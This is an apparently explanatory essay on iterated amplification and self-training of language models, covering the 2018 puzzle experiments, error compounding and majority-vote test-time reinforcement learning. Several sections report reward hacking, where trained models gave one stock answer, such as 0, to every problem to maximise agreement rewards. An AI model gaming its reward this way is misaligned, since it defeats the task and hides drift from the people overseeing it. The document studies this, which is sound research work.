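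Wei Dai asked how far behind it would be, which prompted the pessimistic estimates of development time described earlier. The estimates assume that OpenAI has $10 million a year and that the rest of the world does not change. In the full table, X is the time OpenAI would need to build an unrestricted system, and each row gives the chance that an aligned system would take no longer than the time shown.

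| Time allowed | Ofer's probability |
|---|---|
| X (no delay) | 0.1% |
| 1.1 X | 3% |
| 1.5 X | 4% |
| 2 X | 5% |
| 5 X | 10% |
| 10 X | 30% |
| 100 X | 60% |

That leaves a 40 per cent chance that it would take more than a hundred times as long, or never succeed. Ofer admitted having no strong evidence either way.

The Go results show how much a restriction on training methods could weaken a program. If safety had required DeepMind to use the older network design, with a separate network for each job, the program would have been about 1,200 Elo points weaker with the same games and search. Nobody knows whether safe training would rule out designs that improve performance that much.

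Christiano told Yudkowsky that a proposal with "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". He was talking about computation and Ofer about development time, so their figures can't be compared directly, since a system might take years longer to design and then run at full speed. But if a tenfold delay in development is as bad as a tenfold increase in computation, Ofer's table gives the proposal at most a 30 per cent chance.

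Wei Dai mostly shared Ofer's view. A developer who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than one who also has to optimize for safety. Wei Dai was troubled that people such as Christiano, who had thought about the details for longer, were more hopeful, and that it wasn't clear whether to defer to them. Another participant estimated about a 50 per cent chance that things would turn out fine without any coordination between developers, and Wei Dai asked what exactly that estimate covered.

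Ofer and Wei Dai disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Ofer thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but that it would probably need help from governments, perhaps including limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power. Wei Dai worried that the evidence for such measures would come too late. If work on safe distillation makes little progress, optimists can say that the researchers chose the wrong method or started too early, and no one will be able to prove that the task was too hard.

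## The 2018 experiments without an external reward

In October 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published experiments testing whether iterated amplification can learn a task when nobody scores the final answers. They ran the experiments partly because iterated amplification is less well grounded than AlphaGo Zero. They chose puzzles that an ordinary computer program can solve, so they could measure how often the trained model was right, but they didn't use the program's solutions in training.

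### Five puzzles with exact basic questions

In each puzzle, the model X receives a context, such as a list of definitions or a map of connected points, and then has to answer questions about it. A short program the researchers wrote plays the part of H, the person who splits up questions. H never sees the whole context. It can send subquestions to X and ask a few kinds of basic question, which a computer answers immediately and correctly without X. The last column of the table shows how many times H was consulted during training.

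| Puzzle | Question for X | Basic questions | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k applications of a shuffle σ? | Where does σ send x? | Apply half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z)? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
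| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | What is f for one string? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y along one-way links? | Is there a link from x to y? What is a random neighbour of x? | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
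| Union find | Each tree of connected points has one labelled point. What is the label in the tree containing x? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label in its tree | 20,000 |

The puzzles start at size 8 and grow to 64. Christiano and colleagues increased the size whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers. This rule can be applied without the correct answers, but a model that had learned to copy wrong answers would also meet it.

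The shortest-path puzzle is the one most like AlphaGo Zero. Most of the other decompositions turn a question into smaller ones of the same kind, but here H begins by asking X for the first point on the route from x to y, which is the original question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are linked to x, H asks X how far each is from y and returns the nearer one, which becomes X's training target. (In the paper's appendix, H measures the distance to the first candidate instead of to y, evidently a misprint.) X's guess therefore guides a small search, and H picks the result using X's distance estimates. The random neighbours serve the same purpose as the noise in AlphaGo Zero's priors, since they let the search find an option that X would never have produced.

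### Learning the powers of a permutation

A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1. Applying σ twice to 1 gives σ²(1) = 2, and applying it three times gives σ³(1) = 7. In the full-sized puzzle, σ rearranges 64 items and X has to answer questions about powers up to 63.

H uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

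One example question is "What is σ¹³(1)?" Early in training, X can't help, but H can answer questions about σ³ by looking up three values of σ. Since σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 2 and σ(2) = 7, H finds that σ³(1) = 7. X trains on many answers like this one until it can give them directly. H can then find σ⁶(1) by asking X for σ³(1), which is 7, and for σ³(7), which is 4. X learns to answer questions about σ⁶ as well. Finally, H asks X for σ⁶(1), which is 4, and σ⁶(4), which is 2, and looks up σ(2) = 7. So σ¹³(1) is 7, and X trains on that answer although nobody gave it the true value of σ¹³(1) or told it whether 7 was right.

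X can't memorize these facts, because every new context has a different σ. It has to learn a general method for reading a list of 64 pairs and following the chain.

These steps all happen at once, and H′, the model that imitates H, does most of H's work. Like H, H′ never sees the whole context. To save computation, X processes each context once and reuses the result for many questions, including subquestions. Christiano and colleagues say this made training about ten times faster.

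### Accuracy and cost

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. Iterated amplification came close to its accuracy on all five puzzles but needed somewhat more training steps. A third of the test questions were about puzzles of the smallest size, which would raise the score of a model that had learned only the easy cases. However, the researchers report that the curves look essentially the same for the hardest puzzles reached so far.

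Christiano and colleagues hoped at most to match supervised learning, because the supervised model gets a correct label for every question, whereas X gets only answers that it helped to produce. They therefore consider a small loss of speed acceptable.

Each question took about twice as much computation as in supervised learning. Producing one amplified answer took several calls to both models, and X then trained on that answer about ten times before the system discarded it. Producing the answer therefore required about as much computation as training on it. The runs took no longer than supervised learning, because a second machine produced the answers in parallel.

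The reduction in expert help was far larger. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while H′ needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Even with only 10 million labels, supervised learning would have used more than 400 labels for every call to H in the puzzle that needed the most calls. For permutation powering, H′ only has to learn the two rules above.

Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks would need many more examples, since imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. They expect the general advantage to remain. But the counts in the table exclude the exact answers to basic questions, which a computer kept supplying after H′ replaced H.

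### How errors spread from one level to the next

The questions about permutations fall into five levels. H can answer questions about powers 2 and 3 entirely by looking things up. Answering questions about powers 4 to 7 requires correct answers about powers 2 and 3, answering questions about powers 8 to 15 requires correct answers about powers 4 to 7, and so on up to powers 32 to 63.

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level during training. The amplified system soon gets almost everything right at the lowest level. X improves later and is always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system, which it imitates. The amplified system's accuracy at the second level is slightly below X's at the first, because each second-level answer needs several correct answers from X. X's accuracy at the second level is lower still, and the pattern repeats up to the fifth level. Every curve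 drops briefly whenever the puzzles get bigger.

In AlphaGo Zero, search still played far better than the network alone after 40 days of training. In the 2018 experiments, each puzzle has a right answer that can't be improved on. Once the amplified system is nearly always right at some level, X has a steady target there and can catch up. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well X could match the amplified system on a task where the amplified answers keep improving.

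Small losses at each level could add up to a large one. As an illustration, suppose that X reproduces the amplified answer correctly 99 per cent of the time, that every answer needs two correct subanswers from the level below, and that all errors are independent. If a_d is X's accuracy at level d, and basic questions count as level 0 with an accuracy of 1, then

a_d = 0.99 × (a_{d−1})²

| Level | Calculation | X's accuracy |
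|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.99³ | 97% |
| 3 | 0.99⁷ | 93% |
| 4 | 0.99¹⁵ | 86% |
| 5 | 0.99³¹ | 73% |
| 6 | 0.99⁶³ | 53% |

The exponent is 63 because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 imitated answers all have to be right. Wildcard search has these six levels when the pattern is six stars, while permutation powering stops at the fifth. Supervised learning avoids the problem because its labels are correct at every level.

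X did much better than this in the experiments, partly because it kept training on all the levels together. In the calculation, each level is finished before the next one starts, so its errors are permanent. In the experiments, when X improved at one level, the targets for the next level improved too, and the system soon discarded the old ones. If continued training raises the accuracy of imitation from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the calculated figure for six levels rises from 53 to 94 per cent.

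Christiano and colleagues also used weight averaging. They produced training targets with a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 batches, instead of the latest version of X. A full run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches. A bad update then has little immediate effect on the targets, so X is less likely to start learning from its own temporary mistakes. In early experiments, this seemed to make training more stable without slowing it much. AlphaGo Zero also delayed using a new network, but it did so to test in matches whether the new network was stronger than the old one. Averaging doesn't test whether X has improved, and it can't remove a mistake that every recent version of X makes.

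H can also catch some mistakes. In the shortest path puzzle, it checks whether the point X suggests is linked to x. If the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, H returns a question mark instead of an answer. Exact basic questions therefore help H check X's replies as well as answer the easiest questions. The permutation puzzle has no such check, since any of the 64 items could be the right answer.

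Imitation may also not always reduce accuracy. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* describes a small-scale rerun of the 2018 system with an overseer that sometimes fails. X learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that was teaching it. This is possible if the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because a network that learns the general rule fits most of the training answers and has no simple way to fit the mistakes. A consistent mistake looks like part of the rule, so the network could learn it too. According to the report, experiments this small don't yield many insights. The result still counts against Christiano and colleagues' explanation that X is always less accurate because it is trained to imitate.

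*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) reports both outcomes in a simpler loop, in which models train on their own direct answers to slightly harder problems without splitting them up. One model first trained on correct answers to additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then trained on its own answers to problems one digit longer each round, and was nearly perfect at 100 digits. If it had lost 1 per cent of its accuracy in each of those 84 rounds, only about 43 per cent of its answers would have been right. But in multiplication and in finding routes through mazes, errors accumulated until training failed. Lee and colleagues made training work on these tasks by filtering the answers by length and majority vote, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

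### What took the place of the game result

The experiments had no external reward in the sense that nobody told X whether its answers to hard questions were right. But the basic questions had exact answers that didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

As in the earlier game with four endings, the basic answers and the rules for combining them determine every other answer in a puzzle like permutation powering. If σ is known, the rules determine σ² and σ³, then every power up to σ⁷, and so on. The true answers are therefore the only fixed point, which the researchers could have known without training a network. They needed the experiments to find out whether training would reach that point when X copies imperfectly and its targets change as it learns. In these five puzzles, training was stable enough to come close.

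The experiments answer part of Yudkowsky's objection by showing that a loop can make progress on hard questions without a score for its final answers, such as a game result. But they don't apply to his recurrent Go network, which had no exact basic answers to build on, and they don't show what happens when the basic answers come from a person who may be wrong.

Outside puzzles, the extent to which basic questions could have exact answers depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone asking about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H could look at small parts of the document as needed. What a given line says is a matter of fact, but whether it describes a serious risk is a judgement for which no computer can supply the correct answer.

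Christiano and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They wrote the decompositions themselves, for puzzles that were easy to decompose. They say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways in which people would do it. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear among them, which the designer of a realistic system would have to ensure. Evans and colleagues add that each puzzle had its own model, trained from scratch, so no model had to learn several kinds of decomposition.

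The puzzles, such as finding σ¹³(1), also require no value judgments. To compare two transit systems, by contrast, H would have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth and which risks are acceptable. The experiments are evidence about capability, but they don't show whether repeated amplification and distillation would preserve a person's aims.

### Later experiments with imperfect foundations

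In 2019, Evans and colleagues wrote that the 2018 paper was the only one to have implemented the proposal. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since studied a closely related method in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, and cite iterated amplification as a precedent. As in the 2018 experiments, their models train on answers assembled from their own answers to easier questions. The 2018 experiments had exact basic answers, correct rules and training questions that covered everything needed, and Shin and colleagues examined what happens when each of these is missing.

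One experiment varied the quality of the basic answers in a puzzle about finding a route through a grid of rooms. The model first learns to cross one room, and a program then joins its routes into longer ones. A model that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9 per cent on 2 to 13 rooms. One that began with 79.9 per cent ended with only 19.4 per cent.

If a route were right whenever the model crossed every room correctly, and errors in different rooms were independent, those starting accuracies would give averages of about 96 and 25 per cent. The weaker model's initial errors therefore explain most of its poor result. The stronger model lost about 15 percentage points more than its initial errors explain, so it lost further accuracy in later rounds despite a very good start.

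Shin and colleagues then tried a faulty rule for addition. It splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the results side by side. For 1133 + 2244, it correctly joins 33 and 77 to make 3377. For 1160 + 2245, it joins 33 and 105 to make 33105 instead of 3405. Both block sums are correct, but the rule ignores the carry. Models that trained on these answers improved at first and then got worse.

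Removing the examples with a carry between blocks restored the improvement. The models also learned to solve sums with such carries, perhaps because they had seen carries inside the blocks. This is encouraging, since X might learn to answer some questions that H can't split correctly. But the researchers knew exactly when their rule would fail, whereas a person who splits a question badly may not realize it.

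Correct training answers weren't always enough either. In another puzzle, the model must find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule joins two strings and keeps the longer of their two runs, so it misses a run that continues across the join. Joining 01111 to 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four. Filtering removes the wrong answers, but the remaining examples never contain a run longer than those in the pieces. The models had high accuracy overall, but with or without the filter, they were almost always wrong when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the pieces.

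## Language models trained on their own improved answers

In the 2018 puzzles, a computer kept supplying exact answers to the basic questions. Several groups have since run a similar loop on language models without that help. The model uses extra computation to improve its answers and then trains on the improved answers, while the researchers use the correct answers only to measure progress. Developers more often train models on mathematics and code that a program can check, which provides an external objective. Because the experiments without that help have no such objective, they come closer than Go or the puzzles to the situation Yudkowsky worried about. They don't fully test Christiano's proposal, because no person splits up the questions or combines the answers.

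### Ways to improve an answer

The simplest method is majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program returns the most common final answer. This amplifies one model by calling it many times, with a counting rule in place of AlphaGo Zero's tree search or the person in iterated amplification.

In longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps in a single long call before answering. Each step can draw on the earlier ones, much as Christiano's "think longer" relied on a shared set of notes.

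In self-critique, one call proposes an answer and another judges or revises it. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes Branch-Solve-Merge, in which the model plans how to divide a task, handles the parts in separate calls and merges the results. This is the closest of these methods to what H does in iterated amplification. But the model divides the task itself, so a flaw in its judgement can affect both the plan and the answers.

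All of these can feed the same training loop. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes it in general terms as one in which a model verifies its own outputs, filters or reweights them accordingly, and distils what remains. The loop depends on a generation-verification gap, meaning the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. This gap corresponds to G, the lead that search provides, in the earlier formula for playing strength.

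### What voting does to a yes-or-no question

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and a program takes the majority of five independent samples. The vote is right if at least three of the samples are. The general formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, gives for five samples

V(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for p = 0.4. Suppose the model trains until a single answer is as accurate as the vote was, and the program then takes a new vote.

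| Rounds of training | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The loop has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, but the one at ½ is unstable because any small lead grows. The model converges to always giving whichever answer was more likely at the start.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose the model initially answers correctly 60 per cent of the time on seven questions out of ten and 40 per cent of the time on the other three, for an average of 54 per cent. After enough rounds of training, it always gets the seven right and the three wrong, so its average is 70 per cent. A majority vote over a very large number of the original model's answers would have scored the same. In this simple picture, training lets the model produce its existing majority answer with less computation,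 like the distillation in Yudkowsky's recurrent network.

The 60 per cent has to apply to each question separately. A model that always solves six problems out of ten and always fails the other four also averages 60 per cent, but voting doesn't raise its score.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can be the most frequent with far fewer than half the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. However, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most frequent answer isn't always correct and may reflect a systematic bias.

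### Turning slow answers into fast ones

Yu and colleagues tested a single round of distillation on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. One task was to join the last letter of each word in a list, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30.0 per cent right when it answered directly and 44.5 per cent when it first rephrased the question in more detail and then answered the new version.

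The researchers ran the slower method eight times on each training question and kept the majority answer, discarding questions that had no majority. They then trained the model to give those answers directly, without the rephrasing. Its accuracy rose to 98.0 per cent.

That is far above the 44.5 per cent of the method it copied, but the training answers had also been filtered by a vote. Without the filter, the trained model still reached 87.5 per cent. As in the small rerun of the 2018 system, the trained model did better than the method it copied, probably because that method's mistakes were scattered. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, gave 69.5 per cent, so more than half of the total gain didn't need the rephrasing.

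In a second task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. Direct answers were right 56.1 per cent of the time, and the slower method was right 77.2 per cent of the time. Distillation kept nearly all of this improvement, at 75.7 per cent. Training on filtered direct answers didn't help on this task (54.5 per cent), so voting alone doesn't explain the improvement.

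A third experiment used trivia questions that came with a misleading opinion. The model rewrote each question in one call to remove the bias and answered it in a second, which raised accuracy from 51.6 to 76.0 per cent. The distilled model reached 81.3 per cent and wrote about a third as much text as the model answering directly.

But Yu and colleagues could not distil complex mathematical reasoning into direct answers. This fits the warning by Evans and colleagues about the limits of distillation. The experiments described next avoid the problem by letting the trained model keep its written reasoning, and they repeat the loop many times.

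### Early gains from majority votes

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote to compute a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Of these solutions, 32 are used for training, and each gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded solutions, including their reasoning, so a single attempt becomes more likely to reach the answer a vote would have chosen.

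The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt, before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
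| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Scores rose a lot in mathematics, but in science they rose only slightly or fell. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

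Zuo and colleagues also found that models could exceed the ceiling implied by the simple picture above. After training on AMC, the 1.5B model's single attempts were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote of 16 attempts by the original model. This could not have happened if the model's answers to each question had only moved towards their initial majority, so what it learned on one question must have helped it with others. Training on one test also improved the 7B model's scores on the other tests.

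Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, report a smaller benefit from test-time training with the same 7B model. They compared the model's vote over 32 samples before and after training, and describe the gains as limited but noticeable. Training improves single attempts more than it improves votes, because voting already gave the original model much of the benefit.

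Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the 1.5B model on each separately. Before training, it solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems but 36.3 per cent of those at the third level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2 per cent were right. The model may have done worse on the easiest problems because its answers ran past the limit or were badly formatted, and training on agreement between samples could correct either fault without improving its mathematics. Accuracy rose by only 16.8 points on the hardest level, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

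### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, the answer that won the 7B model's vote was initially right only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the correct answer is 7 and ten solutions end in 3, 3, 3, 7, 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The answer 3 wins the vote, so the three solutions ending in 3 wrongly receive a reward and the one ending in 7 wrongly receives none. But the other six are wrong and receive nothing, just as they would have with the correct label.

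Zuo and colleagues think this is an important reason the method works on hard problems. The 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks, though, because the model solved about 13 per cent of these problems in one attempt. A program that gave every solution a reward of 0 would therefore have been right about 87 per cent of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example, six of the ten rewards are correct, but training still makes the answer 3 more likely and the answer 7 less likely.

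### What happened on longer training

Shafayat and colleagues used almost the same method on larger collections of problems and measured accuracy on competitions that were not in the training data. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each of the three collections. With two of them, training on the vote's answers worked about as well as training on correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed with a second collection when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

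The reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to produce essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward depends only on whether the samples agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to everything is therefore an optimal policy, and may be easier to learn than mathematics.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two solutions from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. In its reasoning, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It also calculated the top speed of a wheel correctly and again answered 0, and both solutions earned the full reward.

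In such cases the damage may be mostly limited to the last line of the output. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority votes did about as well on programming and general knowledge tests after a collapse as before it. The damage to Shafayat and colleagues' model was evidently broader, since it wrote random text.

Other rewards that a model can compute for itself also fail eventually. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. One reward favoured high probability for the whole text, which made the answers too short, and two others encouraged repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

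He and colleagues also proved a version of the voting result above. If the leading answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had stated a similar result. He and colleagues then trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already favored. The model switched from a wrong answer to the right one in two cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in one.

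### Why larger training sets collapse

A proof about one problem doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. It also doesn't explain another finding by He and colleagues. In their experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more always led to collapse, even though more data usually makes training safer.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems soon settles on one answer to each. All its samples then agree, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them and training barely changes the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can raise its reward on all of them by habitually giving one standard answer.

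Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. Each of N yes-or-no questions has log-odds of a "yes" answer given by

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question with strength λ. In a language model, v could be a general tendency to say yes or a preference for a particular number. Each uᵢ receives a 1/N share of the training signal, but v receives a contribution from every question.

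If half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, their contributions to v cancel. If chance then produces slightly more "yes" votes, training raises v, which moves every question a little towards yes and makes the surplus larger in the next votes. With more questions, each one settles on its own answer more slowly, but v grows just as fast, so v has more time to dominate the answers.

With votes of three samples, this feedback grows while the probabilities of "yes" are between about 21 and 79 per cent. Outside that range, the answers are settled enough that a push shared across the questions doesn't change them. Ding calculates the number of questions above which they all end with the same answer. Doubling λ reduces that number to about a quarter of its value, and starting with a more confident model raises it.

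Ding tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that the component caused the collapse in that network, but the theory was poor at predicting which runs would fail. When Ding rewarded a balanced mix of answers, a different shared pattern took over and accuracy still suffered.

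AlphaGo Zero's network also shares its parameters across all positions, so one bad habit could affect every game. But a program that answered every position with the same move would soon lose, and the game results would correct it. A majority vote among a language model's sampled answers can't correct a habit that all the samples share.

### What delayed the collapse

The most reliable remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early. They held back 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on other tests was also near its best then. Like DeepMind's check on AlphaGo Zero's resignations, this uses very few correct answers, but it still brings back an external objective.

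Another remedy was to take all the labels from the original model's votes and never update them. This made training much more stable, and it worked about as well as training with fresh votes. The result counts against the analogy with AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned from a search that kept getting stronger. If one round of voting produces labels as useful as those from repeated rounds, repeating the voting adds little and risks collapse.

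Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. It did not collapse during three passes over the data, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on correct answers to the full set. Selecting the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most worked as well as selecting them by true difficulty. Iterated amplification has to move on to harder questions, but Shafayat and colleagues found that training on harder problems led to collapse sooner.

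The model's initial knowledge also matters. He and colleagues found that the vote-based rewards of Llama-3.1-8B had become almost entirely wrong by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The rewards of a related Qwen model, which had first been trained on a stronger system's reasoning, stayed more than 80 per cent accurate throughout. Across seven models, those whose rewards took longer to fail also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

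### More correct or more consistent

On an optimistic reading, voting works when the model already knows enough, so it should work better with stronger models. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more, and their trained models surpassed the accuracy of the initial vote, which shows that models can learn something useful across problems. They wrote that such methods could enable "unbounded lifelong learning". A stronger starting model would have more correct majorities to reinforce, and by Ding's calculation a more confident one would be harder to destabilise.

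But the same experiments show that accuracy can improve even when the majority vote is wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect and trained it on those votes. Its accuracy on the labels soon fell to zero, yet its scores on AIME and AMC rose. Ding also cites work in which random rewards helped some models. So a higher score after self-training doesn't prove that the votes taught the model correct answers. They may have made it use abilities it already had more consistently.

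*From the Inside Out* (2026) separates consistency from correctness more directly. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024, agreement between its samples rose much faster in training with majority votes than in training with correct answers, but the extra agreement did not make the model more accurate.

This evidence supports the optimistic reading for short training and small sets of problems, and the sceptical reading for a loop meant to run indefinitely. He et al., whose paper shares several authors with *TTRL*, conclude that rewards from inside the model can't keep creating new abilities. Yudkowsky's point about needing an outside standard therefore applies well to voting, but less directly to iterated amplification, where H could reject 0 as a quantity of sugar.

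Like the 2018 experiments, these studies provide very little evidence about alignment, because a mathematics score doesn't show what a system would try to do for its user. The collapse does show a training loop drifting from the correct answers its designers wanted to the agreement between samples that they measured. The researchers noticed because they had an answer key. If a system's advice gradually stopped reflecting its overseer's values, its samples could agree just as much, and there would be no answer key to reveal the change.

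### Adding a check to the loop

Several newer methods try to make the majority vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if agreement is strong, and otherwise focuses on ruling out unlikely answers. Other methods compare the model's answers across rewordings of a question, or step in when a correct answer seems to be disappearing from the samples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, says these measures reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers, and that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says there is no settled theory of when to trust majority-vote labels.

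Checking the work can be more informative than counting answers. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that 3 × 7 + 5 is right. The model proposed solutions and was rewarded according to its own judgments of whether they were correct.

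The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model found incorrect solutions that it accepted when judging its own work. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The version without this training succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts the researchers tried, so the method depends on the model being a competent judge.

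He and colleagues classify this reward as external, although the same model is the judge. The term is fair to the extent that the model does the arithmetic correctly, because the arithmetic then determines the verdict. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool, which can override a common but wrong answer before training reinforces it.

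## Whether hard questions divide as a game tree does

In most of those experiments, the language model answered each question as a whole. The 2018 puzzles were divided, but by rules that the researchers knew to be correct. In Go, the rules determine the subquestions and how to use their answers, but to use iterated amplification on real questions, a person has to work out both.

### What the rules of Go supply

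The rules list every legal move from a position, and each move leads to exactly one new position. The new position is a problem of the same kind, so the same network can evaluate it. The rule for combining the results never changes either. If V(s) is the value of position s to the player about to move, and both sides play perfectly, then

V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′) among the positions s′ that one move can reach

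The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A search only has to choose which branches to explore first.

For iterated amplification, the corresponding formula is

A = C(Q, X(Q₁), …, X(Qₖ))

H, the person in charge, chooses the subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ, and C is whatever H does with the model's replies. H may not think of the right subquestions, or may weigh the replies badly.

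A Go position also contains all the information needed to judge it, whereas a copy of the model that receives a subquestion has only what H included. H may leave out a fact whose importance isn't obvious yet, and such omissions are a common cause of failure in the experiments below.

Evans and colleagues give an example from school mathematics: find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. One way to split the problem is to write f as the polynomial 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and put in x = 1 to get 9. Each step is easy and needs only the previous result. But the person who chose these steps already knew some calculus, including that a polynomial is convenient to differentiate.

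Some mathematics is closer to Go. Evans and colleagues say that many problems in formal languages, such as proving theorems, divide naturally through brute-force search. Problems in ordinary language often have no obvious decomposition, and Evans and colleagues doubt that the way people usually solve these problems would give the most useful one. Researchers would have to find out which decompositions help and then train people to produce them.

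### Why a small advantage might be enough

Christiano and colleagues concede that solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But a group of copies needs only a small lead over one copy, such as 10 per cent. Over 25 rounds, performance would multiply by nearly 11 if each new model kept all of that lead, and by a little over 3 if it kept half. This calculation assumes that the lead stays the same as the questions get harder, which critics doubt.

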